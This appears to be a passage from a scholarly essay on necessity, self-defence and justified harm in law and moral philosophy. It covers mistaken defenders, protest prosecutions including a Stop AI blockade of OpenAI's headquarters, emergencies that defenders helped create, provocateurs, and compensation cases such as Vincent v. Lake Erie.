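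A distant danger is usually less certain, and Lazar's comparison can include that uncertainty. If only one predicted attack in ten would really have happened, killing 100 suspected attackers would save at most ten victims, and 90 of the dead would have hurt nobody. A strict rule about imminence may therefore be worth keeping in law even if imminence is only evidence of necessity. People who feel threatened often predict badly, and the rule stops them from relying on their own predictions. But it also restricts the few people who, like the captive, have good reason not to wait.

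### When a reasonable defender is wrong

The figures for the knife attacks describe what a defender could know in advance, which may differ from the facts of a particular attack. Suppose shooting works whenever breaking an arm would. In 90 of the 100 attacks, the bar would have been enough, in five only the gun would have worked, and in the last five nothing would have. A woman who shoots in all 100 cases therefore kills 95 men, although only five of those killings were in fact necessary, and she has no way of knowing which five.

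Kent Greenawalt, who doubted that the law should systematically separate justifications from excuses, would not hold these hidden facts against her, because he thinks a reasonable belief is enough to justify an act. Hurd (1999), in *Justification and Excuse, Wrongdoing and Culpability*, presents Greenawalt's view in order to reject it. In one of Greenawalt's cases, a meter reader circles a woman's house, and she reasonably believes that he intends to kill her and that she can stop him only by shooting. Greenawalt thinks she is "warranted" in shooting him, by which he means justified. He thinks the same of a firefighter who burns down a row of houses to save a town from a forest fire, even if the fire dies out before reaching them.

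Hurd's own view is that an act is justified only if the best moral theory permits it, whatever the agent believed. The agent's beliefs determine whether she is to blame. The woman therefore did wrong by shooting the meter reader, but she has an excuse. Edwards reached the same conclusion about the harmless man with the samurai sword. A sincere belief alone would not excuse the woman, because Hurd also holds people culpable if they fail to draw the right conclusion from the evidence they have.

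Greenawalt and Hurd agree that the meter reader may shoot back. Greenawalt takes this to mean that both people in a fight can be justified. He also gives the example of a passer-by who sees two men struggling with a teenage boy and tries to rescue him. The men are undercover police officers making a lawful arrest. Greenawalt thinks the rescuer is justified in intervening and the officers in resisting him. The example comes from a New York case, *People v. Young* (1962), in which the state's highest court upheld the conviction of Young, the rescuer. Greenawalt thought Young deserved praise for intervening.

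Hurd wants to keep the usual view that nobody may justifiably prevent a justified act. On her account, only the police and the meter reader are in the right, so outsiders who know the facts can tell whom to help. Greenawalt can reply that outsiders should act on their own evidence. A neighbour who recognises the meter reader has good reason to stop the woman, even though she has good reason to shoot. In practice, a well-informed neighbour should often do the same thing under either theory.

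Greenawalt and Hurd also nearly agree about rights. Greenawalt describes an innocent woman, Megan, whom the police arrest because strong evidence points to her. He says she has a right not to be arrested, but the officer is justified in arresting her. If he says the same about the meter reader, he can accept that the woman in that case infringed an innocent man's right. He and Hurd would still disagree about whether she should have acted as she did.

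A defender who is sincerely and reasonably mistaken about the danger would not be blameworthy on either view. Greenawalt would add that we should want the next person with the same evidence to do the same. Hurd would say that the defender breached her duty to the person she harmed and we should wish she had acted differently.

Hurd seems right about the meter reader, who threatened nobody. The woman's evidence, however good, can't take away his right not to be shot. Greenawalt's view is more useful to the woman at the window, who can act only on what she knows and so can't follow a rule like "Shoot only if he is really a murderer." In *Unwitting Justification*, Westen (2018) considers two objections of this kind from Uwe Steinhoff, who argues that a theory based on the facts gives people no guidance and makes justified self-defence practically impossible. The second objection resembles the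 problem of the 95 deaths, only five of which were actually necessary. Westen replies that this objection depends on a mistaken idea of necessity and applies just as much to Steinhoff's own theory.

Neither Greenawalt's account nor Hurd's protects a defender whose belief is sincere but careless, and legal systems treat such defenders differently. In English law, an honest belief in an attack can support self-defence even if it was unreasonable. California treats a killing based on an honest but unreasonable belief as manslaughter instead of murder. Under the Model Penal Code, a person who carelessly misjudges the need for harm can still be guilty of an offence that requires only carelessness.

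### Acting rightly without knowing it

The opposite mistake is to act without knowing the facts that justify the act. Westen takes an example from Steinhoff. Jill has always wanted to murder Earl because she dislikes his nose. She sees him in a restaurant and shoots him dead. At that moment Earl is about to murder a business rival, and shooting him is the only way to prevent it, but Jill doesn't know this.

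On Greenawalt's view, Jill has no justification because she had no good reason for what she did. On Hurd's view, if the best moral theory permits killing Earl to save the rival, then killing him was not wrong, though Jill is culpable for intending a murder. Westen, who also thinks the facts should decide, shows that Hurd's view would not let Jill go free. She intended to kill a man and believed she had no justification for it, which is enough to make her guilty of attempted murder whether the law defines justification by facts or by beliefs.

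The remaining dispute is whether to convict her of murder or only of attempted murder. This affects her sentence, because the law everywhere punishes at least some failed attempts less severely than completed crimes. Westen argues that the answer depends on why results should matter to punishment. He takes his explanation from Plato's *Laws* and applies it to three groups of cases: those where people are relieved by the outcome, those where they do not regret it, and those where they do. He concludes that the cases in at least two of the three groups are attempts.

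This also helps with the case of a patient who hits his doctor without knowing that the doctor is about to kill him. A court could convict the patient of attempted assault without holding that the doctor had a right not to be hit. The patient is at fault for what he was willing to do, but the doctor has no valid complaint about being hit.

Westen doubts that anyone can document a real case of this kind, except perhaps one from 1850. In that case, an English court held that the defendant, Dadson, was not justified in shooting a felon, because he did not know that the man was committing a felony.

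### Protesters who plead necessity

Protesters who break the law often say that they did it to prevent a much greater harm. In the United States, the judge usually decides first whether they have enough evidence on each part of this defence for a jury to consider it. Many of these defences fail at that stage.

A necessity plea succeeded in Minneapolis where the danger was close at hand. In October 2024 police ticketed Jess Sundin, Emily Newberg and Sarah Martin for positioning their cars to protect a pro-Palestinian march. The *Court Trial Order* (2025) lists the charge as impeding traffic, a petty misdemeanour. Judge Bev Benson tried the case without a jury and acquitted all three. She found that they "had no legal alternative" and that breaking the law had directly prevented the harm, according to Unicorn Riot's *Car Marshals Protecting Pro-Palestine Protest Acquitted in Minnesota Court*.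 Because the plea concerned the marchers' safety, she did not have to consider whether the march would help anyone in Gaza.

In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court explained why broader pleas usually fail. Protesters had disrupted a tax office in Arizona to protest against American aid to El Salvador. The court held that necessity is never a defence to indirect civil disobedience, in which people break one law to protest against a different law or policy. It reasoned that disrupting a tax office was unlikely to end the aid, and that the protesters could always petition Congress.

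Some state judges have been more receptive to climate activists. In January 2016 five people stood trial in Washington State for blockading a railway. Judge Anthony Howard let them argue necessity, which Common Dreams (2016) described as a first for an American trial over climate action. He later told the jurors not to consider the defence. They convicted the activists of trespass but acquitted them of obstruction. Seattle Weekly reported that each received a 90-day suspended sentence and four had to pay a $200 fine plus fees.

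In October 2016 another group of five closed emergency valves on pipelines that carried oil from Canada's tar sands into four northern states. Judges in North Dakota and Montana did not let jurors consider necessity, and juries convicted a defendant in each state. A Minnesota judge allowed the defence, but in 2018 he acquitted the activists before they could present it, because the prosecution had not shown that they damaged the pipeline.

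The defence received the most attention in Washington, where the trial judge had refused to let Ken Ward plead necessity. In *State v. Ward* (2019), the state's Court of Appeals reversed his conviction. Ward had offered evidence that he had campaigned lawfully for decades with little success, and that civil disobedience had worked in the past. The court held that a jury should have decided whether he reasonably believed his act was necessary and whether he had a reasonable legal alternative. It did not decide that he was right. Closing a valve has a more direct effect than disrupting a tax office, because it stops the oil for a few hours. But that makes almost no difference to the climate, so Ward's case depended heavily on what the protest might lead other people to do.

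### The trial over OpenAI's entrance

On Saturday, 22 February 2025, members of the group Stop AI chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat down in front of it. KQED reported that the offices were closed. One of the protesters, Wynd Kaufmyn, had taught at City College of San Francisco for about 40 years. OpenAI called the police, who told the protesters they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. They refused, and officers cited them and cut the chain, according to the SF District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*.

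The protesters did not deny what they had done, but claimed it was justified. Just before he locked the door, Guido Reichstadter said that they had a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to their lives. For an earlier trial over blockades in 2024, Stop AI had announced that "our actions were justified because OpenAI is building something that could kill everyone".

On the morning Kaufmyn's trial began in June 2026, the judge had not yet decided whether to let her plead necessity, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. Her lawyer had subpoenaed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to support the plea, but a court had quashed the subpoena in December. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, did testify before the jury as an expert witness.

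The jurors convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. Judge Michael Begert then dismissed the business interference charge because of First Amendment issues, according to her lawyer in Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. Begert sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she expected to serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She began her sentence in August. Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity* described her as apparently the first person to go to jail for protesting against AI development.

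An Israeli news article, ynet's *הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (2026), reported that her fears did not persuade the jury that she was justified in breaking the law. But neither the District Attorney's announcement nor Gazetteer SF's coverage mentions what Begert told the jurors about necessity, and juries do not give reasons for their verdicts. It is therefore unclear whether the jurors were asked to consider the defence and, if they rejected it, which element failed.

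California's standard jury instruction shows where the plea was weak. A defendant has to prove that she acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm, that she had no adequate legal alternative, and that her act did not create a greater danger than the one she was trying to avoid. She must also have believed the act was necessary, and her belief must have been reasonable. She must not have contributed substantially to the emergency.

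The balance of harms favours Kaufmyn, since a chain on a door is trivial compared with human extinction. Her sincerity was also hard to doubt, and Russell's testimony could help to show that her fear was reasonable. It is less clear that there was an emergency. In November 2025 she told reporters that she and her co-defendants believed there was "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years". She could argue that, like the captive, she had no reason to wait until the last moment. But the captive knows what the kidnapper intends and when he means to act, whereas the protesters had only disputed predictions about the danger and its timing.

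The plea was weakest on whether Kaufmyn had alternatives. She could have protested on the sidewalk a few feet away, and blocking the entrance to a closed office could hardly slow OpenAI's research. Lazar's test depends on how much extra protection the chain provided. Reichstadter answered that the blockades had drawn attention around the world, but publicity helps only if it leads someone who can stop the company to act. After her sentencing, Kaufmyn said that Stop AI was turning to the legislators in City Hall because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". A prosecutor could argue that this lawful alternative had been available all along.

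She might therefore have been right about the danger and still have failed the necessity condition. If she reasonably but wrongly believed that the blockade would help avert the danger, Greenawalt would call her justified and Hurd would say she had an excuse.

California law may also make a defendant's mistake about the law itself relevant. In a case about animal-rights activists, the state's Court of Appeal rejected the necessity defence but held that a defendant could argue that he had honestly believed it applied to him. Duane Morris' *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case* explains that such a mistake could defeat charges that require a specific intent, including trespass with intent to interfere with a business. The activist had obtained legal opinions from a law professor and a former prosecutor before he acted. Kaufmyn faced the same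 kind of trespass charge. But a protester making this argument would need evidence that she had sincerely believed her conduct was lawful, and many people who practise civil disobedience expect to be breaking the law.

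## When the defender helped to create the danger

California denies the necessity defence to anyone who contributed substantially to the emergency, even if the harmful act was the best option left. Suppose a camper goes for a walk on a dry, windy afternoon and leaves his campfire burning. The fire spreads through the forest towards a town. When he comes back, the only way to stop the fire is to burn a neighbour's field so that it runs out of fuel. He burns the field and saves the town.

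Anyone else there should have done the same, and the camper had an extra reason to, because he had put the town in danger. Ferzan (2013), in *Provocateurs*, makes a similar point about Iago, whose lies about Desdemona drive Othello to kill her. If Iago could have stopped Othello, he would have had a duty to do so, even if it meant some sacrifice.

The neighbour has still lost his crops through the camper's fault. He can't reasonably say that the camper should have let the town burn, but he can complain that the camper didn't put out the campfire. So the plea of necessity can succeed for burning the field, while the camper remains to blame for leaving the campfire burning an hour earlier.

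### How much fault the defender bears

The camper was negligent, meaning he failed to notice a risk he should have noticed. If he had seen that the wind might spread the fire and gone for his walk anyway, he would have been reckless. It would have been worse if he had hated the neighbour and started the forest fire to have a reason to burn the field. Robinson (1985), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense*, calls such a person a "grand schemer". At the other extreme, the camper would have been entirely innocent if the fire had started because a hidden defect made his new stove blow up.

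It also matters what the defender was at fault for. In Robinson's version of the story, a defective exhaust on a camper van starts the fire. The driver might be careless about the exhaust without having any reason to expect a spark. He might expect a spark but not a forest fire, or a forest fire but not one that threatened a town. A rule based only on whether he was "at fault" in creating the emergency doesn't specify which of these things he should have foreseen.

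### Three rules for the same fire

The simplest rule is forfeiture, which takes the defence away. DeGirolami (2009), in *Culpability in Creating the Choice of Evils*, surveyed the American states and found none that allowed the defence to someone who had created the emergency on purpose. The most common rule, used in New York and several other states, denies it to anyone who was at all at fault. Under that rule the camper is guilty of intentionally burning the field, since he did intend to burn it. The law treats him like someone who burnt it out of spite, although his only fault was carelessness with a campfire.

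A few states go further and deny the defence to anyone whose conduct helped cause the emergency, whether or not he was at fault. Colorado's statute does this, so the owner of the defective stove could lose his defence too. The Model Penal Code's commentary points out that such a rule would also deny the defence to a man who speeds to get his pregnant wife to hospital.

Section 3.02(2) of the Model Penal Code takes a middle course. A person who was reckless or negligent in bringing about the emergency loses the defence only for offences where "recklessness or negligence, as the case may be, suffices to establish culpability". The negligent camper can still plead necessity to a charge of intentional arson, but not to a charge of negligent burning, if his state has such an offence. Hawaii's *Choice of evils* statute retains this rule, and DeGirolami counted five other states that had copied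 it almost word for word.

This is much fairer to the camper, but section 3.02(2) doesn't mention people who create an emergency on purpose. On a literal reading, the grand schemer keeps his whole defence while the careless camper loses part of his. DeGirolami thinks courts should avoid this result by reading the section as denying the schemer a defence to intentional offences. That is sensible, though judges would have to supply a rule that the drafters left out.

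Robinson proposed a third approach, which keeps the camper's defence for burning the field but punishes him for his earlier conduct with the campfire. If he should have realised when he left the campfire that it might force someone to burn a field, he is guilty of negligently causing the field's destruction. If he did realise it, he is guilty of causing the destruction recklessly, and if it was his aim, of causing it intentionally. He may also be guilty of burning the forest.

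The table compares the verdicts on the loss of the field.

| How the fire began | Forfeiture for any fault | Model Penal Code | Robinson's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocently | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Negligently | Guilty of intentional burning | Guilty only of an offence that negligence suffices to commit | Guilty of negligently causing the loss, if he should have foreseen it |
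| Recklessly | Guilty of intentional burning | Guilty only of an offence that recklessness suffices to commit | Guilty of recklessly causing the loss, if he foresaw the risk of it |
| As part of a scheme to burn the field | Guilty of intentional burning | Unclear, but probably guilty of intentional burning | Guilty of intentionally causing the loss |

A careless defendant often gets the same verdict under the code as under Robinson's approach, but Robinson's approach has better results for other people. Suppose a firefighter helps the camper burn the field. If the camper has forfeited his defence, the firefighter is acting lawfully and the camper is committing a crime, though they are doing the same thing for the same purpose. The neighbour might even be allowed to save his crops by stopping the camper by force, though the town would then burn. Robinson avoids both results because he treats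 burning the field as justified, whoever does it.

Now suppose the fire brigade burns the field before the camper returns. Forfeiting the defence makes no difference to the camper, because he did not burn the field and needs no defence. Robinson would still hold him responsible for its loss. That seems right, since the neighbour has lost the same crops through the same carelessness.

Robinson would convict the schemer of intentionally causing the field to burn, even though the burning was justified by the time it happened, because nothing justified it when the schemer lit the first fire. On this view, the schemer caused two harms, the forest fire and the burning that it made necessary. Robinson considered convicting him only of an attempt, but rejected the idea because criminals could then reduce their punishment by deliberately creating emergencies.

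Alexander (2012), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, sees no theoretical puzzle here, because a person can be culpable at one time and blameless later without either fact affecting the other. According to Christopher (2017), in *Exculpation as Inculpation*, most theorists would allow a contrived defence but punish the person for contriving it, while the law mostly bars the defence.

### States that contribute to their own emergencies

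International law uses forfeiture too. Under Article 25 of the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts* (2001), a state may not plead necessity unless breaking its obligation was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The breach must also not seriously damage an essential interest of the states owed the obligation, or of the international community. Even then, the plea fails if the state "has contributed to the situation of necessity".

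The International Court of Justice applied an earlier draft of this rule in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997). Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed by treaty in 1977 to build a system of dams and locks on the Danube. Hungary suspended its work at Nagymaros in 1989 and later abandoned it, arguing that the project threatened Budapest's drinking water and the region's wildlife. The judges accepted that a state could have an essential interest in protecting its environment. But they found the dangers were too uncertain or distant, and Hungary had other ways to deal with them.

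They added that Hungary could not have relied on necessity even if it had proved the danger, because it had helped to bring the situation about. It had signed the treaty after extensive scientific studies. In 1983 it had asked to slow the work down, and early in 1989 it had asked to speed it up, only to suspend it three months later. (AI developers would face a similar difficulty if they had helped to start the race that they cite.)

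The Model Penal Code grades a defendant's fault, but under Article 25 a state loses the whole plea of necessity once its contribution to the danger is substantial and not merely incidental, the threshold set out in the commission's commentary. A great deal can therefore depend on one disputed judgment about the state's contribution. After Argentina's financial collapse in 2001, foreign investors sued it over its emergency measures. The arbitration tribunal in *CMS v. Argentina* (2005) rejected the plea partly because the government's own policies had contributed significantly to the crisis. The tribunal in *LG&E v. Argentina* (2006) found that the investors had not proved such a contribution, and accepted the plea for the worst period.

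Forfeiture is easier to defend for states than for the camper, because a state that loses its plea usually has to pay compensation rather than face a criminal conviction. (Article 27 leaves open whether a state must pay even when its plea succeeds.) Still, the people who need the emergency measures may have had no part in the policies that made those measures necessary. If a government neglects its hospitals and then breaks a trade treaty to get medicine during an epidemic, its patients are as innocent as the people of the town.

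### Provocateurs

The owner of the burnt field did nothing wrong, but when someone provokes an attack on himself, the person he later harms in self-defence has also done wrong. In *State v. Riley* (1999), a judge in Washington State imagined a white supremacist who goes to the funeral of a black civil rights leader and shouts racial insults without threatening anybody. When mourners rush at him, he draws a gun and kills several of them.

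Most people would deny a plea of self-defence to a man who insults mourners and then uses force against them when they attack him. Yet the mourners have no right to attack him, since insults, unlike an assault, don't make a person liable to defensive harm.

Robinson would treat such cases like the fire. He imagines a man who writes to a violent enemy and falsely claims to have the enemy's stolen watch. The man expects the enemy to attack, and plans to kill him in self-defence. Robinson would convict the man of murder, or at least attempted murder, for sending the letter, but would treat the killing itself as justified.

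Ferzan thinks this misplaces the wrong. She argues that the obvious thing to forbid the supremacist is shooting the mourners. Starting a fight can change what the two sides may do to each other, whereas starting a forest fire does not change whether someone may burn a field to stop it. On her view, a provocateur loses his right to fight back because he knowingly risked an attack without a good enough reason. The mourners still wrong him if they attack, so both sides act wrongly if he fights back.

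Under Ferzan's two conditions, many people who provoke violence keep the right to defend themselves. Someone who uses a racial slur without knowing what it means keeps this right because he did not realise he was running a risk. So does a woman who leaves her house after a bully has threatened to shoot her if she does. She knows the risk, but she is entitled to walk down the street, and Ferzan does not want the bully's threats to restrict where she may go.

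The hardest case for Ferzan comes from the film *Death Wish*, in which a man poses as an easy target in parks and on the subway so he can kill the muggers who attack him. Walking through a park is permissible, and he could say that he plans to kill only people he'll be justified in killing. Ferzan answers that the man is a vigilante who takes over the state's job of dealing with criminals, which he may not do where the state works reasonably well. This explains why the public may object to his plan. It is less clear why his vigilantism should give a mugger who comes at him with a knife any protection the mugger would otherwise lack.

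### People whom forfeiture leaves in danger

Robinson objects to forfeiture because a camper who expects to be convicted for burning the field may hesitate, and the townspeople may die because of his mistake. The objection is weaker if the camper knows he could also be punished for their deaths, but a frightened man may still run away. If the law instead punishes him for leaving the campfire, he has no such reason to let the town burn.

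DeGirolami defends forfeiture with a case based on one he argued as a prosecutor in Massachusetts. Joe and Jane come home after a night of drinking, and Jane suffers a serious head wound. She says Joe stabbed her with a broken bottle, while he says he bumped into her by accident. He can't find a phone or get help from a neighbour, so he drives her to hospital while still drunk. DeGirolami argues that a court must do more than compare harms to decide whether the drive was justified. It should also consider what Joe deserves, and a man who created the emergency by committing a crime may not deserve the law's approval for his response.

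DeGirolami, however, would make the bar on the necessity defence a presumption that defendants can rebut. It would apply when a defendant's intentional, knowing or reckless crime directly caused the emergency. The defendant could rebut it with some evidence that he had not caused the emergency in this way, or that the harm he avoided clearly and substantially outweighed the harm he did. Prosecutors would then have to disprove the justification beyond reasonable doubt.

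The negligent camper would keep his defence under this proposal, and even a reckless one could probably regain it, because a town is worth so much more than a field. The presumption would matter mainly in closer cases, where it is less obvious that the defendant should have acted. Even then, a court can punish Joe for the stabbing without also punishing him for driving Jane to hospital. DeGirolami's concern about desert is a good reason to convict Joe of the stabbing, but a weaker reason to deny him a defence for the drive, when the alternative may have been to let Jane bleed to death.

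The provocateur is in a different position, because forfeiture exposes him to a danger he caused. Even so, it seems harsh to make him accept death for an insult. Ferzan holds that he loses the right to defend himself only against the kind of attack he foresaw, so a man who expects a punch may still defend himself against a gun. Oddly, this means that a man who mildly insults someone he knows to be murderous could lose the right to resist being killed, while a man who says something far crueller and expects only a shove could keep it. The first man could also be worse off than someone who throws a punch, since an aggressor normally keeps the right to resist a wildly excessive response.

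American self-defence statutes have a similar problem. Many restore the right of self-defence to someone who started a fight if he withdraws and makes this clear to the other person, but that helps little if the other person is already shooting. Robinson points out that, under some statutes, a passenger who pushes someone to get onto a bus first could lose the right to defend himself when that person pulls out a gun. Iowa's statute avoids this by restoring the right when the other person's response is grossly disproportionate and puts the one who started the fight in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

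A better rule for provocateurs would reduce their protection according to their share of responsibility for the attack. Lazar's comparison of defensive options could include this rule by giving the supremacist's safety less weight than an innocent person's. He would then have to run, or accept some injury, before using serious force against people he had deliberately enraged. He could still push a mourner away to escape, but not stand his ground and kill several mourners.

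## What is owed after a justified harm

The camper owes his neighbour for the burnt crops because he left a campfire burning on a windy afternoon. Suppose lightning had started the forest fire instead. Burning the field would still have been right, and nobody would have been at fault, but the neighbour would have lost the same crops. Many people think the neighbour should get something even then, such as money or at least a visit and an explanation. Philosophers call whatever is left over after a justified harm a moral remainder, and some take it as evidence that the harm wronged its victim.

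### The hiker in the cabin

The best-known argument of this kind is in Feinberg's *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (1977). A backpacker caught in a blizzard in high mountains finds a cabin that its owner has boarded up for the winter. He smashes a window and shelters there for three days, eating the owner's food and burning the furniture to keep warm. He is plainly justified in all this.

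Feinberg thinks almost everyone would agree that the hiker must pay for the food, the window and the furniture, for the same reason that a borrower must repay a debt. If the owner had no right against the break-in, she might deserve sympathy or charity, but the hiker could hardly have a duty to compensate her. So he must have infringed her right, though he did not violate it. But nobody thinks that a person who kills an attacker in self-defence owes compensation to the attacker's heirs.

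Feinberg adds that it might be appropriate for the hiker to thank the owner and express regret for the damage. The thanks are weak evidence of a right, since the owner was absent and didn't intentionally give him anything.

Specificationists such as Shafer-Landau would reply that the owner's right already had an exception for freezing hikers. They can also limit the exception to people who will pay for what they use. The hiker would then owe money without having acted against anyone's right. Feinberg's argument therefore depends on why the hiker has to pay, and judges had considered that question long before he wrote.

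### Two boats in two storms

In November 1904, Sylvester Ploof was sailing on Lake Champlain with his wife and two children when a violent storm caught them. He tied his sloop to a dock on an island owned by Henry Putnam. Putnam's servant untied it, and the storm drove it ashore, destroying the boat and injuring the family. In *Sylvester A. Ploof v. Henry W. Putnam* (1908), Judge Munson held for the Vermont Supreme Court that necessity can justify entering someone else's land, especially to save a life. If Ploof's account was true, he was not trespassing and Putnam was liable for the servant's act. A jury later found for Ploof, and the court upheld the verdict in *Sylvester A. Ploof v. Henry Putnam* (1910).

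Putnam did not claim that the sloop had damaged his dock, so Munson did not have to decide whether Ploof would have owed him for repairs. That question came up in *Vincent v. Lake Erie*. On 27 November 1905 the steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota. By the time it finished, around 10 p.m., the wind had reached fifty miles an hour and no tug would come. The crew kept the ship tied up and replaced lines that frayed or broke, sometimes with thicker ones. The waves kept lifting the ship and throwing it against the dock. The dock's owners sued for $1,200, and a jury awarded them $500.

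The Supreme Court of Minnesota (1910) upheld the award, although the majority thought the crew had shown good judgment, since casting off in such a storm would have been highly imprudent and nobody could have foreseen how violent it would be. The shipowner still had to pay because the crew had deliberately saved the ship by keeping it tied to the dock, which damaged the dock. If the ropes had broken without anyone's carelessness and the ship had drifted into another dock, the shipowner would have owed nothing. The majority compared the crew to people who take a valuable cable from the dock to secure their ship, and to a starving man who is not morally guilty for taking food but must pay for it once he can.

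Judge Lewis dissented, joined by one colleague. He thought the damage was an unavoidable accident. He read the majority as conceding that the shipowner would have owed nothing if the first ropes had held, or if the crew had used the stronger ones from the start. He therefore found it hard to see why the shipowner should owe $500 because the crew had replaced a rope. He also thought that anyone who builds a dock and contracts with ships to moor there accepts the risk of storms.

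Lewis was right that liability should not depend on whether the ropes had to be replaced, since the dock suffered the same damage either way. But one could equally conclude that the shipowner should have paid even if the first ropes had held. His argument about the contract is stronger, because a dock owner can include the risk of storm damage in the mooring fee. That argument does not apply to the hiker, who had no contract with anybody.

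Christie (2006) argues in *The Unwarranted Conclusions Drawn From Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* that philosophers have relied too heavily on the case. No life was in danger on the *Reynolds*. The crew could safely change the ropes, and one witness thought that the worst outcome of moving the ship was running aground on soft mud. Christie compares a guest who parks in a friend's driveway at the beach and whose car a storm then throws against the house. Most people would not bill the guest for the damage, but they might if he had chained the car to the porch to keep it from washing away, knowing that it would smash the railings.

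Christie also holds that someone who destroys property to save a human life owes no compensation, and that most legal authority supports him. The legal philosopher Jules Coleman disagrees. In Coleman's example, a diabetic named Hal loses his insulin and takes some from the house of another diabetic, Carla, after checking that she has enough left for the day. Coleman thinks Hal was justified but must compensate Carla.

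An old English decision described by Munson supports Christie's view. A ferryman was carrying 47 passengers by barge from Gravesend to London when a storm threatened to sink it, and one passenger threw another's casket overboard. The judges held that this was lawful and that the casket's owner had to bear the loss, unless the ferryman had overloaded the barge, in which case the owner could recover from him. But the casket would have sunk with the barge anyway, whereas the cabin's owner would have kept her window and furniture if the hiker had frozen outside. She therefore has a better claim to compensation than the casket's owner.

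### Incomplete privilege

In 1926 Francis Bohlen, an American scholar of tort law, called the combined result of the two boat cases an "incomplete privilege" to enter or damage property. The owner may not resist but can still claim for the damage, which a complete privilege would also rule out. Under *Ploof*, Putnam had to let the sloop stay, but on the reasoning in *Vincent* he could have charged Ploof for any damage to the dock.

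Bohlen holds that the privilege is usually incomplete when someone acts to protect his own interests or those of another private person. The danger gives the hiker a good reason to enter the cabin, but not to leave the owner to pay for the harm after the danger has passed. The American Law Institute adopted this approach in its restatements of tort law, though Christie thinks decided cases gave it very little support.

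Lawyers have explained the shipowner's duty to pay in at least three ways. It might be what remains of the dock owners' right to keep people out. It might rest on a narrower wrong, so that the shipowner may use the dock but wrongs its owners if he then refuses to pay. Or it might stop him from keeping a benefit he gained at their expense. The last explanation does not seem enough. If the *Reynolds* had battered the dock all night and sunk at dawn, its owner would have gained nothing, but it would be strange if losing the ship cancelled his debt.

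A complete privilege covers some people who act for the public. In *Surocco v. Geary* (1853), the Supreme Court of California denied compensation to the owner of a house that a San Francisco official had ordered blown up to stop a fire from spreading. This is probably because officials might hesitate in a fire if they had to pay for the houses themselves, rather than because the owner had a weaker right than the owners of the dock in Duluth. Payment therefore seems to be an unreliable sign that someone has infringed a right. The city could pay instead of the official, and the Minnesota judges assumed that the public normally must pay when it takes private property in an emergency.

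### Payment between states

International law has a similar rule. Under the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts*, a successful plea of necessity "precludes" the wrongfulness of what a state did. Under Article 27, however, the state must meet its obligation again once the emergency has passed, and the plea leaves open "the question of compensation for any material loss".

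After an ordinary wrongful act, a state must stop the act, offer a promise not to repeat it if the circumstances call for one, and make full reparation, which covers moral as well as material damage and may include a formal apology. After a successful plea of necessity, only the question of payment for material loss remains open. The International Law Commission did not say when a state must pay, because the possible cases vary too much. But if a state never had to pay, it could protect itself at an innocent neighbour's expense.

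Article 27 seems to show that one can owe compensation without having done wrong. But in the dispute over the Danube dams, the International Court of Justice said that even if Hungary's plea had succeeded, this would not have meant that Hungary had complied with the treaty or that its obligations had ended. Hungary would only have escaped responsibility, and it accepted that it would still have owed its partner compensation. On that description, Hungary still breached a duty, and Gardner and Thomson would recognise the breach as a justified wrong. The commission's word "wrongfulness" can't settle the philosophical dispute, because it may refer only to the legal consequences of a breach.

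### Compensation as a price

*Explaining Compensatory Duties* (2010) proposes that people have a single duty either not to harm or to compensate for the harm they do. It rejects the idea that the duty to pay comes from breaching a duty not to harm. On this account, a hiker who breaks a window and pays for it has done everything the duty required, just as a driver who pays to leave his car in a car park has not wronged the owner and then made up for it.

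As it stands, this account would let a rich man smash windows for fun as long as he paid for them. A supporter can reply that he breaches some other duty, perhaps one against treating people's homes with contempt. The penniless hiker is harder to explain. If he will never be able to pay, he can fulfil the duty only by staying outside and freezing. Surely he may go in, but then he breaches a duty for a good enough reason, and the account was meant to avoid justified breaches. The supporter could excuse people from paying until they can, as the Minnesota judges did for the starving man, but someone who never gets the money would then owe nothing in practice.

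*Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism* goes further and denies that infringing a right always creates a duty to compensate. One of its arguments appeals to luck egalitarianism, roughly the view that it is unfair for people to be worse off than others through bad luck. The hiker didn't choose the blizzard any more than the owner did, so it isn't obvious that the hiker should bear the whole cost. Perhaps they should split it, or all hikers and cabin owners should pay into a fund. If so, the hiker could infringe the owner's right without owing full compensation. Chapman's introduction to a book on compensatory justice describes Loren Lomasky's contrary view that the justified break-in upsets a moral balance between the two people, which only compensation can restore.

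It is worth testing these accounts on a loss that money can't repair. Feinberg borrows an example from Thomson in which an aggressor ties a child to the front of his tank and drives at a man who has nowhere to hide. The man has an antitank gun and fires it, killing them both. Feinberg thinks he is presumably justified and owes the aggressor's heirs nothing, but has a strong obligation to "set things straight somehow" with the child's parents. (Anyone who doubts that saving one life can justify killing an innocent child can imagine five people in the tank's path.)

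No payment can compensate the child. If the man's duty was either not to kill her or to compensate her, he could have fulfilled it only by not shooting. He has therefore breached it, so his act is again a justified wrong. The alternative is that the duty lapses when compensation is impossible, but then he would owe less to the child he killed than to the owner of a window he broke. He could pay her parents, but that would compensate them for their own loss. If she were an orphan, there might be nobody to pay, but her death would require no less of a response.

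The price account is plausible for damage to docks and cabins, but much less so for deaths. This does not make Feinberg's original argument sound. Even if other justified harms do wrong their victims, the hiker's payment is not evidence of a wrong if it can be explained as a price.

### Regret and guilt

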